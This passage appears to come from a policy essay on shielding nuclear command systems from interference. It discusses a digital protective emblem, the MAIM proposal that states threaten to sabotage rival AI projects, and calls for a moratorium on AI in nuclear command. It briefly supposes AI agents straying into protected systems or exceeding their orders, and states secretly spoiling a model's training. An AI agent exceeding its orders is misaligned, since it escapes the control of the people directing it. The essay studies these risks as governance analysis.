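A digital mark could show intruders which systems are off limits without a list of protected systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing one for medical and humanitarian computer systems. Emblems such as the red cross have marked people and buildings that armies must spare in war for more than 160 years. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the digital emblem would extend this marking to digital assets, including hospitals' computer infrastructure. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity,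 and Trust* reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has formed a working group on the emblem. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) reports that the project's second phase launched in Geneva on 9 July 2026, with Switzerland and Microsoft among the partners.

Machine-readable marks suit systems that share buildings and networks with others. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* notes that attackers may struggle to tell protected services from surrounding digital infrastructure, and argues that such marks matter more as cyber operations become automated. A nuclear version could help when AI agents stray into protected systems. A military could program its agents to check every computer they enter for the mark and withdraw if they find it, without an officer having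 to recognise the system.

However, the operators of a nuclear command network, unlike those of a hospital, usually don't want others to know where it is. A mark visible from the internet would guide spies to the most valuable computers. A mark visible only from inside the network would reveal less, but an intruder would already have broken a ban on entry by the time it saw the mark. That version would help when entry was accidental or an agent had exceeded its orders, but a spy who found the mark might take it as proof of having reached the right place.

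A mark also offers no physical or technical protection. ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) says that the digital emblem is not a cybersecurity tool, just as the painted emblems are not shields. The newsletter's introduction to Seydtaghia in *ICRC launches a digital emblem* notes that it remains to be seen whether armed forces and hackers will respect the emblem, even for hospitals. Hackers have already broken into servers that held the ICRC's data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

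Misuse of a protective mark would be harder to control with nuclear systems than with hospitals. Outsiders can visit a hospital and see that it treats patients, but no neutral inspector could enter a nuclear command centre to check that each marked computer belonged there. A mark would therefore not solve the shielding problem by itself. It would work best combined with separation and a limit on the number of marks.

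### Conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A broad rule might forbid the kind of sabotage that some people want states to threaten. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others by building far more powerful AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil a model's training or, at the extreme, destroy the data centre. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

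MAIM is aimed at the race for advanced AI, but the same sabotage could also affect nuclear command. A rival might cut the power to a data centre that was training a new model and also running nuclear planning software. Or it might spoil the training without the owner noticing, and the owner might supply the faulty model to its warning officers a year later. The saboteur would have corrupted a nuclear system without meaning to, like the intruder who altered the contractor's radar images.

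The threat of sabotage also makes shielding more attractive. A government racing for dominance could move its nuclear planners into its main AI data centre and then declare the building off limits. If the rule protected the whole building, rivals would have to choose between accepting that government's dominance and breaking a rule meant to prevent nuclear war, and many would probably break the rule.

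Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that MAIM could be stable if states communicate clearly how they would escalate, build AI data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them. Distance would protect civilians but would not address the nuclear risk if a centre also hosted nuclear software. Openness would help more, since an owner could show its rivals that a centre had no nuclear role.

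Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cautiously support deterrence. They argue that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people, would make nuclear conflict more likely. A state that expected its rival to use AGI for domination might start a war to prevent it, especially if the rival could not credibly promise not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation and think that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might also be a safer alternative to racing.

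Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, see some advantages in threats of sabotage, which would slow AI development and require little cooperation. But they rate the risk of war as high, and they think the arrangement would be stable only if states could see one another's AI projects clearly and sabotage them. Security would have to keep advanced AI away from terrorists while still letting rival governments in.

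A state wants above all to keep rival governments out of its nuclear command systems. If it moved an AI project behind the defences of its nuclear network, its rivals could no longer see the project's progress. They might then assume the worst and attack early. Supporters of MAIM therefore have their own reason to want nuclear systems kept separate from the most advanced AI projects.

Other critics doubt that MAIM would work even without a nuclear connection. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that it does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no state could do better by changing only its own policy, and that uncertainty about sabotage would make miscalculation more likely. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. If these critics are right, a rule that got in the way of MAIM would do less harm than MAIM's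 supporters fear.

A non-interference rule could leave this argument unsettled and state that a facility training the most advanced models gains no protection by hosting nuclear software. It could also require the owner to move that software elsewhere. A state could then threaten an AI project without threatening nuclear command, at least in theory. But if the owner left the software there, sabotage would be just as dangerous, even if the owner was to blame. The saboteur would still need to find out what else the building contained before acting.

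### Whether protection would make nuclear AI acceptable

Some people would rather governments stop putting AI into nuclear command than protect it there. An article from the European Leadership Network calls for a moratorium on integrating neural networks, the kind of machine-learning model behind most recent AI, into NC3. The moratorium would ideally include all nine nuclear-armed states and last until they had explored and reduced the risks and adopted formal rules. The article acknowledges this will be difficult because some of them are already reluctant to discuss nuclear arms control.

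Supporters of a moratorium could reasonably object that a promise not to interfere with nuclear AI treats it as a normal part of a nuclear force and could encourage governments to adopt more of it. If an adviser warned that a rival might corrupt a new warning model, a defence minister could answer that the rival had promised not to. That would be a poor answer because nobody can reliably check the promise, but a minister who already wanted the model might still give it.

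States can pursue a moratorium on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) while also protecting AI systems from interference. A moratorium might leave AI in the intelligence agencies that supply NC3 with information, where a rival could still corrupt it. It would also take time to negotiate, and existing systems would remain in use meanwhile. Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) combines principles for using AI responsibly in NC3 with a prohibition on offensive AI capacities, so one framework can address both a state's own systems and threats to others. But it would not satisfy people who reject any use of AI in NC3, because it is based on the premise that some use can be responsible.

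A rule could meet much of the objection by protecting nuclear warning and command "including their software and data", without mentioning AI. This would cover a model and its training data but give them no special status, and a state that removed AI from its nuclear forces would keep the same protection. Governments could add that the rule does not endorse any technology. People who want a ban could support it, since tampering with a warning system is dangerous whether or not the system uses AI.
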